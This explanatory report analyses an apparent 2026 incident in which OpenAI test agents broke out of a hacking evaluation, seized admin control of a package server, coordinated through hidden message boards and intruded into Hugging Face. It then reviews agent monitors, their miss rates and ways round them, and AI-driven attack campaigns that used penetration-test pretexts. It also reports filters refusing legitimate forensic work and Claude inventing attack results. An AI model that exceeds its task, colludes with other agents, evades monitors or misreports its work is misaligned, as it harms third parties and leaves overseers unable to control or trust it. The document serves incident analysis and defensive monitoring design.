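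On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which services answer. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Perhaps the staff expected a hacking test to produce traffic that looked like hacking. But each agent's task was to exploit a flaw in one program, and nobody had asked the agents to scan OpenAI's network. Tracing the sweep to the test therefore did not show that it was allowed.

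The responders apparently also missed a more serious problem, which was that agents had made themselves administrators of Artifactory the evening before and created two accounts there. Agents are first confirmed to have used this access to run commands on the server on 29 June, so stopping the run on the 27th might have prevented that. OpenAI did not discover the takeover until 5 July, nine days after it began.

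The outage on 4 July exposed the agents. Another alert followed the next day. While restoring the server, responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised sections of the package store and plug-ins that could run commands. They opened a security incident, took the server offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. They also blocked the route that agents had used to become administrators and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

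The responders rebuilt the hacked server quickly, and the repair worked at first. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, an agent reached a public website through the server, and by that afternoon agents had a new message board. The responders had fixed the flaws they knew about, but the tests still gave agents a reason to look for others.

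The leaders of the outage response had not realised how much the agents were communicating. Another team at OpenAI had seen the board in May, and other responders had identified it on 27 June, but the information had not reached those leaders. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and that behaviour like this doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents.

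OpenAI's account mentions no further alert in the two weeks after 5 July. During that time the agents got back onto the internet, broke into Hugging Face and stole Artifactory's signing key. The account does not specify whether the monitoring tools missed all this or produced warnings that nobody followed up.

### How Hugging Face connected the signals

Hugging Face found the intrusion with help from a language model, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company's detection system collects records from servers, networks and accounts, and picks out unusual events. A language model then helps separate the events that look like real threats from daily noise. Hugging Face credits the final step, correlation, with revealing the attack. This step links events that may belong together, for instance because they involve the same machine or credential.

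The disclosure doesn't list the events that Hugging Face linked, but the evening of Saturday 11 July shows why linking events would help. The times come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze of a later Hugging Face post. At 19:53 UTC, an agent started a container that could read all its host machine's files. At 21:23, it added a compromised machine to the company's private network. At 22:43, it used a stolen credential to gain administrator rights over several clusters of machines. A systems administrator might do any one of these on a normal day, but all three within three hours, starting from a machine that processes public datasets, would be much harder to explain innocently.

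Hugging Face's disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week", which probably means Monday 13 July. The agents first extracted internal data at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Their last recovered action came at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team cut off network access. This gave the agents about 58 hours inside or around Hugging Face's systems, mostly over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests the weekend contributed to the delay.

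The later post seems to give less credit to correlating signals. According to noze's summary, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but the alerts did not get the priority they needed and nobody pieced them together. The two accounts are compatible if Hugging Face connected the signals only near the end. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that the agents' early probes each produced a signal too weak for staff to escalate. For example, if a system escalates anything that scores 50, ten probes from the same source that score 10 each would not get a person's attention, even though they total 100.

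After recognising the intrusion, Hugging Face closed the two flaws that had let datasets run code or expose files, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution, brought in outside investigators and reported the incident to law enforcement. No account mentions further agent activity in its systems after 13 July, so the containment seems to have worked. Many of the agents had already stopped on 12 July, which left fewer to contain.

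Hugging Face could shut the agents out but could not turn them off, because they ran on OpenAI's computers. It did not know which model they used. OpenAI could have turned them off but did not yet know that they had attacked anyone.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face had to work out what the agents had done before it could decide which credentials to replace and which machines to rebuild. It published the results on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 groups of related actions, according to a long extract in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's interactive replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613 actions.

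| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up a base elsewhere |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Taking over machines at Hugging Face |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and private code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

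Hugging Face could not have reacted to all of these. Anzenna, a security vendor, says the 4,914 actions of the first two days took place in OpenAI's sandbox and at the agents' outside base, before the agents had touched Hugging Face. This slightly overstates the case, because agents checked on 10 July that stolen user credentials worked on Hugging Face's platform, according to OpenAI's records. Still, nearly three quarters of the actions came in the last three days, and 44% on the Saturday alone.

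Much of the evidence came from outside Hugging Face's systems. The agents had used a test application hosted on Modal as their base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from there while working to stop the intrusion. Investigators matched these logs to commands and to answers that the agents had submitted to the test, then compared the logs with Hugging Face's records of its dataset servers. Because only some of the logs were available, the total includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and the agents may have taken many more.

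The agents had also made their data hard to read by cutting it into pieces, compressing it and scrambling it with a key. An ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after reproducing the key. A team that replaced only the credentials found by the ordinary search would have left most of the stolen ones working.

Language models did much of this analysis, and Hugging Face estimates that they did in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. According to noze, Hugging Face's later post names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, whose filters treated analyzing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Running it on its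 own machines also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

The refusals affected the investigation rather than the detection, so they probably did not give the agents much extra time at Hugging Face. They could have delayed identifying which credentials to replace, but the disclosure does not estimate the time lost. Hugging Face does not blame safety measures in general. It advises companies to choose and test in advance a model they can run themselves. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* contains a similar warning against assuming that response tools will accept real attack material.

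Models can also make mistakes when they reconstruct an attack. SANS describes the logs as full of agents' monologues and test code that resembled rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder. It recommends rebuilding machines from clean copies instead of relying on a reconstructed attack path that may include events that never happened. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines. OpenAI's account, written from the side where the attack originated, agrees with Hugging Face's on the main steps. In both accounts, agents first used a dataset file to make a server reveal its files, then used a template to run commands.

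The two sides' evidence is less consistent about the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, but METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the grader worked. A victim's logs can show what an attacking agent did, but they are weak evidence of its motive.

### The link between the two companies

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the intrusion on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. (Willison's timeline, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, gives 16 July.) Neither company recognised the connection.

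At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual requests to the systems that control identities and permissions. The requests came from roles associated with Artifactory. Responders traced them to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read the 956 secrets and gained control of the machine running Artifactory, and one solved its assigned challenge three minutes before the shutdown began.

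The alert gave no indication that Hugging Face was involved. Responders found the connection on 20 July, when they examined files they had preserved from an outside storage account the agents had been using. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two during its own response, and its investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

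If OpenAI had deleted the files to clean up, the link might have taken longer to find. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first noticed the server's name. If it was before 17 July, a fuller exchange that day could have revealed the source of the attack three days sooner.

### Stopping many agents at once

Containment continued after the test runs were stopped. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used to communicate and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also shut down six groups of containers that agents had started and blocked the routes that agents had used to gain control.

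These steps depended on each other. Deleting accounts one at a time would have achieved little while the tests continued, because an agent with the stolen signing key could make itself an administrator again. Only stopping the tests would have left the key for later agents to find, as had already happened once.

OpenAI also had to prevent new runs from starting. It blocked ExploitGym throughout its research systems, initially cut off all outbound network access for research workloads, and eventually removed Artifactory from that environment. It rebuilt the compromised cluster because replacing a machine that an attacker has fully controlled is safer than looking for every change.

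Finding all the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, nine days after the main containment, it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI is now building a tool to find and stop evaluations across the company by task or type of agent, which suggests that responders had no quick way to do so in July.

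### Whether detection or the response failed

Vectra AI, which sells detection software, argues that both companies caught the activity independently, before they had contacted each other. On this view, detection worked, and the lesson is mainly about the response. Vectra AI made this argument before OpenAI's August report described the warnings in May and June.

The alert on 27 June strongly supports this reading. The tool detected the port sweep, and responders identified the test and even the message board. The failure was the decision to let the test continue. The warning in late May also supports this reading, since a team had seen the two behaviours that later made the attack possible.

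OpenAI did not detect the intrusion into Hugging Face independently. The alert on 19 July came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and it concerned a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI learned of its role in the intrusion only by comparing credentials. It has no recorded alert for the agents' return to the internet on 8 July, the substituted container image on 9 July or the theft of the signing key on 13 July. The evidence suggests that detection failed for those ten or so days, unless OpenAI's tools produced warnings that it has not mentioned.

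Hugging Face's tools detected parts of the attack, but an alert does not help if staff do not see it as urgent. Whether this was a failure of detection or of response depends partly on how those terms are defined. Hugging Face needed a faster way to combine several weak signals into one alert urgent enough to wake staff on a Saturday.

More detection rules would have fixed only some of these problems. Elastic, which sells such rules, breaks the attack into steps: a dataset exposed a server's files, a template ran code there, and the agents then gained wider access, collected credentials and moved to other systems. Security tools can look for each step without knowing that an AI agent is behind it, and the SANS Internet Storm Center considers the attack's speed and autonomy new, but not its techniques. Such rules might have helped OpenAI after 8 July. They would have helped Hugging Face less,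 because it already had signals but wasn't connecting them, and they would have made no difference on 27 June, when the alert worked and people decided not to act on it.

SANS recommends planting fake credentials and servers, which would reduce the need to connect weak signals. Legitimate users have no reason to touch a fake credential, so a single attempt to use one is strong evidence of an intruder. The agents at Hugging Face collected and tested credentials, so fake ones might well have caught them early.

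OpenAI's decisions about running its tests seem to have mattered more than its gaps in detection, because the agents could not have attacked Hugging Face if the tests had not been running. But stopping the run on 27 June might not have been enough. OpenAI interrupted its cyber evaluations after the outage, then resumed them on 7 July although its response leaders did not understand how the agents had been working together. A day later, the agents had a new message board.

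## Monitoring systems that review agents' actions

OpenAI already had a monitor that read agents' reasoning and actions when its test agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitor mainly covered the coding agents that employees use, not research runs such as the ExploitGym tests, so its accuracy made no difference to the break-in. OpenAI has since extended it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all published details of how they monitor agents, and OpenAI and Anthropic have also published error rates.

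### One email, from request to shutdown

In an example Microsoft gives to developers of monitors, a user asks an agent to email a customer. The agent looks up the customer's address and prepares the message, but adds a hacker to the BCC line.

The software first records the planned tool call, including the tool's name and both addresses. It then adds the user's request, recent messages, results from earlier tools, the agent's stated reason for the call, and IDs for the agent, the user and the conversation. The hacker's address in the example is obviously suspicious, but if it looked more ordinary, the monitor would need this context to detect that neither the user nor the customer lookup had supplied it.

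A fixed rule can handle simple cases, for instance by forbidding emails that blind-copy anyone outside the company. A language model can also judge cases that nobody wrote a rule for, though less predictably.

After the monitor in the example blocks the email, someone may need to find out why the agent tried to send it. One wrong address might only need a log entry, but if the same address appears in twenty agents' messages, a person should be alerted at once. Blocking the email doesn't remove whatever prompted it from the agent's input, so the agent may try again with another tool. Responders may have to stop the run, revoke the agent's credentials and look for other agents that read the same text.

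One of these steps can fail while the rest work. For example, Microsoft warns that if a customer has not connected its Microsoft 365 software to Defender, Defender still blocks suspicious actions but shows no alerts about them in its portal. The security team might therefore never learn about an attack.

### Auto-review in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. It needs the user's approval to do anything else. Auto-review sends these requests to a second agent instead of the user.

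*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, a post by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), explains why OpenAI built auto-review. Users who tired of approving requests turned off the sandbox or wrote rules that were far too broad. Inside OpenAI, a sizable minority let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which allows almost anything.

The post illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox without review. Auto-review checked the other 720, approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The user was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720.

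The second agent reads the user's messages, the first agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and results, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, a refusal comes with an instruction to the first agent not to seek the same result by a workaround. A user can override a refusal for one retry, but auto-review checks the retry too and can refuse again.

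Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is a rough estimate of its false positive rate. The true rate may be lower, because users sometimes approve dangerous requests without reading them, and auto-review would be right to refuse those.

Trębacz and colleagues used artificial cases to measure how often Auto-review misses dangerous actions, since real traffic contains few of them. Auto-review caught 90.3% of cases where an agent went too far while trying to help. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections meant to make an agent run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When deletions and data tampering are included, the rate for prompt injections drops to 90.2%, although the researchers consider most of the additional misses too minor to block.

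These rates apply only to the actions that auto-review checks. It would not have checked any of the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, even if some had been harmful. The researchers also found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and they do not present it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar feature called auto mode. Claude can read files and edit the user's project without a check, but a second Claude model, used as a classifier, reviews shell commands, web requests and the creation of subagents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier first decides quickly whether to allow or block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the first decision is to block, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons about it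 before making a final decision.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data thefts missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second reading removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Anthropic tested the classifier on only 52 real overeager actions, so the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

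The classifier reads the user's messages and the tool calls, but not Claude's explanations, because those might persuade it to approve an action it should block. METR's model had a similar weakness when it read the July transcripts. Anthropic also withholds tool results from the classifier, since an attacker's text usually arrives in them. A separate filter scans them for hidden instructions. Without the tool results, the classifier can't tell where a value came from. In the fake invoice case, it would have the account number but couldn't check whether the agent had taken it from the supplier records or the attacker's email.

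Anthropic made auto mode the default on several subscription plans in August 2026, after comparing it with human approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one clearly dangerous request among ordinary ones. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same requests. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 earlier requests.

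The testers may have been less careful than usual because they worked on an artificial project, where a mistake would not have damaged anything of their own. Real users do not seem much more careful, since they approve 97% of requests. The test therefore supports replacing hurried approval with auto mode, but not replacing careful review, which Anthropic still recommends for high-stakes changes to live systems.

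Auto mode did far worse in a stress test summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The testers made requests deliberately ambiguous, with things Claude was allowed to change next to things it wasn't. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of the legitimate ones. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier, but auto mode still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that should have reached it. BestHub notes that this does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, which comes from more typical cases. The miss rate is probably higher than 17% for users who give vague instructions.

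Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test both companies' agents with 72 hidden-instruction attacks, each tried ten times. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but an average of only 0.09% succeeded with all permission checks off, so the test provides little evidence about auto mode itself. It is more informative about OpenAI's monitor, because 19.03% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and no review. Auto-review and the sandbox together reduced this to 5.83%, a drop of more than two thirds. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

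### A one-second limit in Copilot Studio

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets companies build agents and connect an outside monitor, which may be Defender, another vendor's product or one they wrote themselves. Before every tool call, Copilot Studio sends the monitor the same kind of information as in the email example. The monitor has one second to allow or block the call.

By default, Copilot Studio runs the tool if the monitor doesn't answer in time, but administrators can choose to block it instead. Engineers call the default failing open and the alternative failing closed. If the system fails open, an attacker who overloads the monitor can get actions through unchecked. If it fails closed, a fault in the monitor stops the agents from working. An agent that makes payments should probably fail closed, while one that looks up opening hours could fail open.

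The limit leaves little time for a language model to reason about a difficult case. Some monitors use only part of the information they receive. According to CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the company's monitor analyses the tool's name and inputs but not the conversation. In the email example, it would analyse the hacker's address but not the user's request, which was only for a message to John Doe. Copilot Studio also can't accept an edited tool call, so if a customer writes a rule to remove sensitive details from a message, CrowdStrike's monitor reports the problem and lets the whole message through.

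Microsoft's documentation gives no error rates, which would depend on the monitor the customer connects. The table compares the three systems' designs.

| | Auto-review | Auto mode | Copilot Studio's check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions reviewed | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | Actions outside a list of safe tools and project edits | Every tool call by agents that plan their own steps |
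| Agent's explanations | Visible updates only | Withheld | Sent, if available |
| Tool results | Included | Withheld | Recent results sent |
| After a refusal | Agent looks for a safer way or asks | Agent looks for a safer way or asks | Agent stops and notifies the user |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | None needed, as the agent stops |

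### Reading reasoning and sequences of actions

OpenAI's other monitor reviews an agent's reasoning and sequence of actions after execution, checking for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI has extended it to training and evaluation runs for its most advanced models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. OpenAI reports that it already monitors all trajectories in full for GPT-6 Astra and similar models.

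According to IT Brief UK, the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories from internal coding agents in its first five months. None triggered the highest severity level. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. That is about seven alerts a day, which a small team could investigate.

The monitor also flagged every case that employees reported separately. This is some evidence that it misses few cases, but employees could report only what they noticed, and the monitor could have missed the same subtle cases they did.

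After the July incident, OpenAI set rules for responding to alerts. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging a problem. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the people paged can end the run. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, an agent that acts every few seconds could keep working for an hour. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page.

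The pause rule is the most important of these changes. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to a test and let the test continue. The new rule would still have required a pause, because the alert was genuine and staff could not have shown that it was false.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure showed that monitors need protection from the agents they watch. The response to a problem also depends on how severe the monitor judges it to be. Only the top severity rating pages the security team immediately. Neither of the two episodes in the disclosure received that rating, and neither run stopped automatically.

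A monitor that reads a model's reasoning also works well only if that reasoning is informative. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's own tests found Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra was more likely to respect safety restrictions. As Anthropic points out, a classifier that checks actions without seeing the reasoning can still catch a harmful action by a model that conceals its aims. Reading the reasoning is still useful because it may catch a model whose actions so far look harmless.

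### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. Each day it produces 9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes about 84 hours of staff time a day, the work of ten or eleven people.

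The general formula is

share of alerts that are real = hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

where h is the share of actions that are harmful, c is the share of harmful actions caught, and f is the false positive rate. Here h is 0.00001, so even a small f produces far more alerts than the harmful actions do. A perfect catch rate would add only one real alert a day. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or one false alarm in every 111,000 harmless actions.

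A second, slower monitor can reduce false alarms. If it read all the alerts and kept 90% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones, staff would receive about 8 real alerts and 10 false ones. This works only if the second monitor makes different mistakes from the first, and it would miss one harmful action that the first had caught. Anthropic's two readings involve the same trade-off, with far fewer false alarms but more misses.

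Error rates per action also add up over a long task. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. At auto mode's 0.4%, the chance is 55%. This is tolerable in auto mode because a false alarm usually leads to one retry instead of ending the task. In a post about a code review tool, OpenAI explains that it accepted somewhat more misses to get fewer false alarms, because people bypass slow or noisy checks. Bypassing is common in Claude Code, where a quarter of interactive sessions in Anthropic's data started with permission checks turned off.

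If agents carried out 5,000 harmful actions in a day during an attack, instead of the usual 10, the same monitor would produce 4,500 real alerts and still only about 1,000 false ones. A sudden rise in alerts is therefore strong evidence of an attack by itself, even if most alerts on a normal day are false. A company can use this signal only if it knows its normal alert rate and somebody is watching the total.

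### What monitoring costs, and who sees the data

The companies publish little about how much computing power monitoring uses. Auto mode uses a small number of extra tokens for each tool call, and Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for them in August. OpenAI plans to use "significantly more" computing power to read agents' reasoning but gives no amount.

Waiting for approval also slows agents down. If an agent makes a call every five seconds and each check takes the full second that Copilot Studio allows, its work takes 20% longer. Both coding agents avoid much of this delay by letting routine actions through unchecked, but some harmful actions escape review as a result.

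The loss of privacy is easier to see in Copilot Studio, where the information sent to the monitor includes users' messages and the results of earlier tool calls. An agent that handles staff absences could send medical details to an outside security company with every tool call. The provider may store or process the data in another region. Microsoft does not let customers choose which information to share, so they can only avoid sharing it by disconnecting the monitor.

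OpenAI's monitor reads full trajectories, so it needs more data than Anthropic's classifier, which does not read tool results. The monitor's records could include passwords or private files that an agent came across. These records would be valuable to an attacker, so a company needs to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

### Harm spread across several agents

Suppose one agent finds a password in a public file and posts it where other agents can read it. A second agent uses the password to log in to a database and copies its records to shared storage. A third sends the copy to an outside website. A monitor that reads each trajectory separately may rate all three as only mildly suspicious, because none contains the whole theft. The third agent's trajectory might not show that the records were private.

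To connect these events, the monitor has to recognise the same item in different trajectories. For credentials, the harness could compute a fingerprint each time a password appears in a tool result or an agent uses one. A fingerprint is a short code derived from the password that does not reveal it. A match would link the agent that found the password to the agent that used it. In July, this could have linked the agent that posted 14 Hugging Face credentials to those that later used them. If an agent scrambled a password before posting it, the posted version would not match the original, so the harness would have to fingerprint the password when an agent first sees it and again when another agent logs in with it.

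Messages are harder to trace because agents don't always use the messaging tool their developers gave them. OpenAI's agents wrote messages in files and then in folder names. A monitor would need a record of every read and write in any storage that agents share, including which agent read an entry before acting.

Each agent also needs its own identity, not a shared login like the one at OpenAI. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft can attach IDs for the conversation, plan, plan step and parent agent to each tool call. These IDs could connect a subagent's action to the agent that assigned it, but they could not connect two agents that use the same folder without sharing a plan.

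No language model could realistically compare every pair of agents. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board make 719,400 pairs. A method that needs less computation would be to search the records for rare items that several agents share, such as a credential or an oddly named folder, and have a model read only those agents' trajectories together. Common items would be useless, since thousands of agents may download the same software package for good reasons. Combining records also intrudes further on privacy, especially when the agents belong to different companies.

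Auto mode already does a limited version of this when one agent delegates work to another. A subagent receives the main agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so a monitor that saw only the subagent would treat the task as authorised by the user. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the instruction before it is sent, when the classifier can still compare it with the user's request. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reads its full action history and adds a warning to the results if something looks wrong.

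The check on outgoing instructions might have stopped the web page attack that Triedman and colleagues studied, because an instruction to run a program does not fit a user's request for a summary. But the July incident involved no such delegation. Agents found each other's notes and decided to act on them, so the check would have had nothing to examine.

Published error rates do not show how well any of these systems detects harm that several agents cause together. Anthropic gives no separate figures for its handoff checks. OpenAI reports that auto-review caught 96.1% of cases in MonitoringBench, a test that counts a case as caught if auto-review would reject at least one action in the trajectory. That measure suits an agent that does something clearly wrong by itself, but reveals little about a plan in which each agent's part looks acceptable. OpenAI also used monitors to track the growth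 of unauthorised messages during training, but did not estimate how many the monitors missed. It is now working on rules for alerting staff to unauthorised coordination between agents.

### OpenAI's claims about July

OpenAI says that the monitor it now runs on agents' reasoning would have paged the security team in July, more than a day before the breach, and that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Both claims are retrospective and come from OpenAI's own tests.

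The timing in the first claim is plausible. By the afternoon of 8 July, about 60 hours before they first extracted internal data from Hugging Face, agents had both internet access and a new message board. An alert about either event would have come well over a day before the extraction. OpenAI does not specify which activity the monitor would have caught.

It is harder to know whether the monitor would have recognised the activity without hindsight. During its investigation, OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the current monitor includes those improvements, finding the same behaviour again is a weak test. OpenAI also doesn't report how many false pages the monitor would have sent over the same days. A monitor that paged staff about every unusual network request would have caught the agents too, but staff might soon have stopped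 taking its pages seriously.

A fairer test would fix the monitor's settings, then run it on incidents its developers had never seen, mixed with weeks of ordinary work. Anthropic has done something similar on a small scale. Apollo Research, a research company, attacked auto mode, and Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve it. Apollo then tested the improved version on other attacks it had kept secret. The improved version caught about half of the secret attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The attacks were artificial, but testing on secret attacks gives better evidence of improvement than replaying familiar ones.

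The claim about auto-review comes from what OpenAI calls preliminary experiments. The company ran auto-review on records of the July agents and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI describes the flagged actions more loosely as "a multitude". It does not give the number of records or the false positive rate.

Flagging an action in a replay also doesn't show that auto-review would have stopped it in use. In Codex, auto-review checks an action only when the agent asks to go beyond the sandbox. The July agents had permission to contact Artifactory and reached the internet by exploiting flaws in it. If Codex had also allowed contact with Artifactory, auto-review might never have checked those requests. OpenAI does not explain whether the replay gave auto-review every action or only the ones it would have checked in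 use.

Catching most dangerous actions may not be enough when hundreds of agents are looking for a way in. If auto-review missed 10% of attempts and ten agents independently tried something dangerous, the chance of at least one success would be 65%. Agents running on the same model often try similar things, so the real figure could be lower. But the July agents shared what they found, so auto-review would have had to either stop the first agent that found Hugging Face's production credentials or catch the many that could use them afterwards.

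## Intrusions run by attackers with AI agents

Auto-review and auto mode monitor agents for the people who run them. Attackers run their own agents without such checks, so outsiders learn about those agents only from the traces they leave. Anthropic found an espionage campaign in requests to its Claude models, Microsoft traced another through logins to its customers' accounts, and Google found a hacking system on a server that its operator had left exposed. Unlike the Hugging Face intrusion, all three had people directing them, but it is harder to tell how much those people left to the agents.

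### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said in its November report that a small number of the attempts succeeded.

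The attackers got past Claude's safety training by claiming to be a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. They also split the work into small tasks, so the requests Claude received rarely looked like a whole attack. The web page attack that Triedman and colleagues studied worked for a similar reason.

The attackers chose the targets and built the software that gave Claude its tasks. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted through stolen data. According to Anthropic's report, the attackers made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, including whether to move from reconnaissance to attack and what data to take.

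Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. That share depends heavily on what is counted. If a model sends 5,000 requests and a person makes 20 decisions, the model has done 99.6% of the steps, even though the person chose whom to attack and what to steal. According to Citizen Portal, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group has since cited the figure, but he was repeating Anthropic's estimate rather than confirming it.

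At the peak of the attack, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first announced the rate as thousands per second but soon corrected it. Even the corrected rate doesn't measure how quickly Claude got into anyone's network.

Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its claims, which Anthropic describes as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

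Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the campaign, banned accounts, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It could do this because the attackers sent their requests through its systems. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider can respond this way.

Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that Claude is capable and that the company is vigilant. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the report for omitting indicators of compromise, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that would let other companies look for the same attackers. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of a model than everyone else did. Tentler's objection looks weaker since the Hugging Face intrusion, but Beaumont's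 criticism still holds because outsiders cannot check the 80–90% figure.

### ARTEX and the ConnectWise compromise

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system to find weaknesses before criminals do. ARTEX is an open-source program in which several AI agents carry out such tests. A developer known as Autumn-27 released it in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). The developer took down the original in October, but copies still circulate.

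ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the user connects one. The FBI examined copies under attackers' control and found that most used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. These models are cheap, and in the FBI's view they have no visible safeguards when the user presents the work as a penetration test. GTG-1002 had to use a similar pretext on Claude.

The best-known attack with ARTEX involved ConnectWise, which sells software to firms that manage other companies' IT. Customers of its Cloud Backup service had given ConnectWise's applications access to their Microsoft 365 accounts. In October 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to sign in as those applications, without needing any employee's password. Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. ConnectWise has not explained how the attackers got the credentials, according to Computer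 Crime Research Center's *Microsoft Ties ConnectWise Cloud Backup Supply Chain Attack to China-Linked Storm-0940* (2026).

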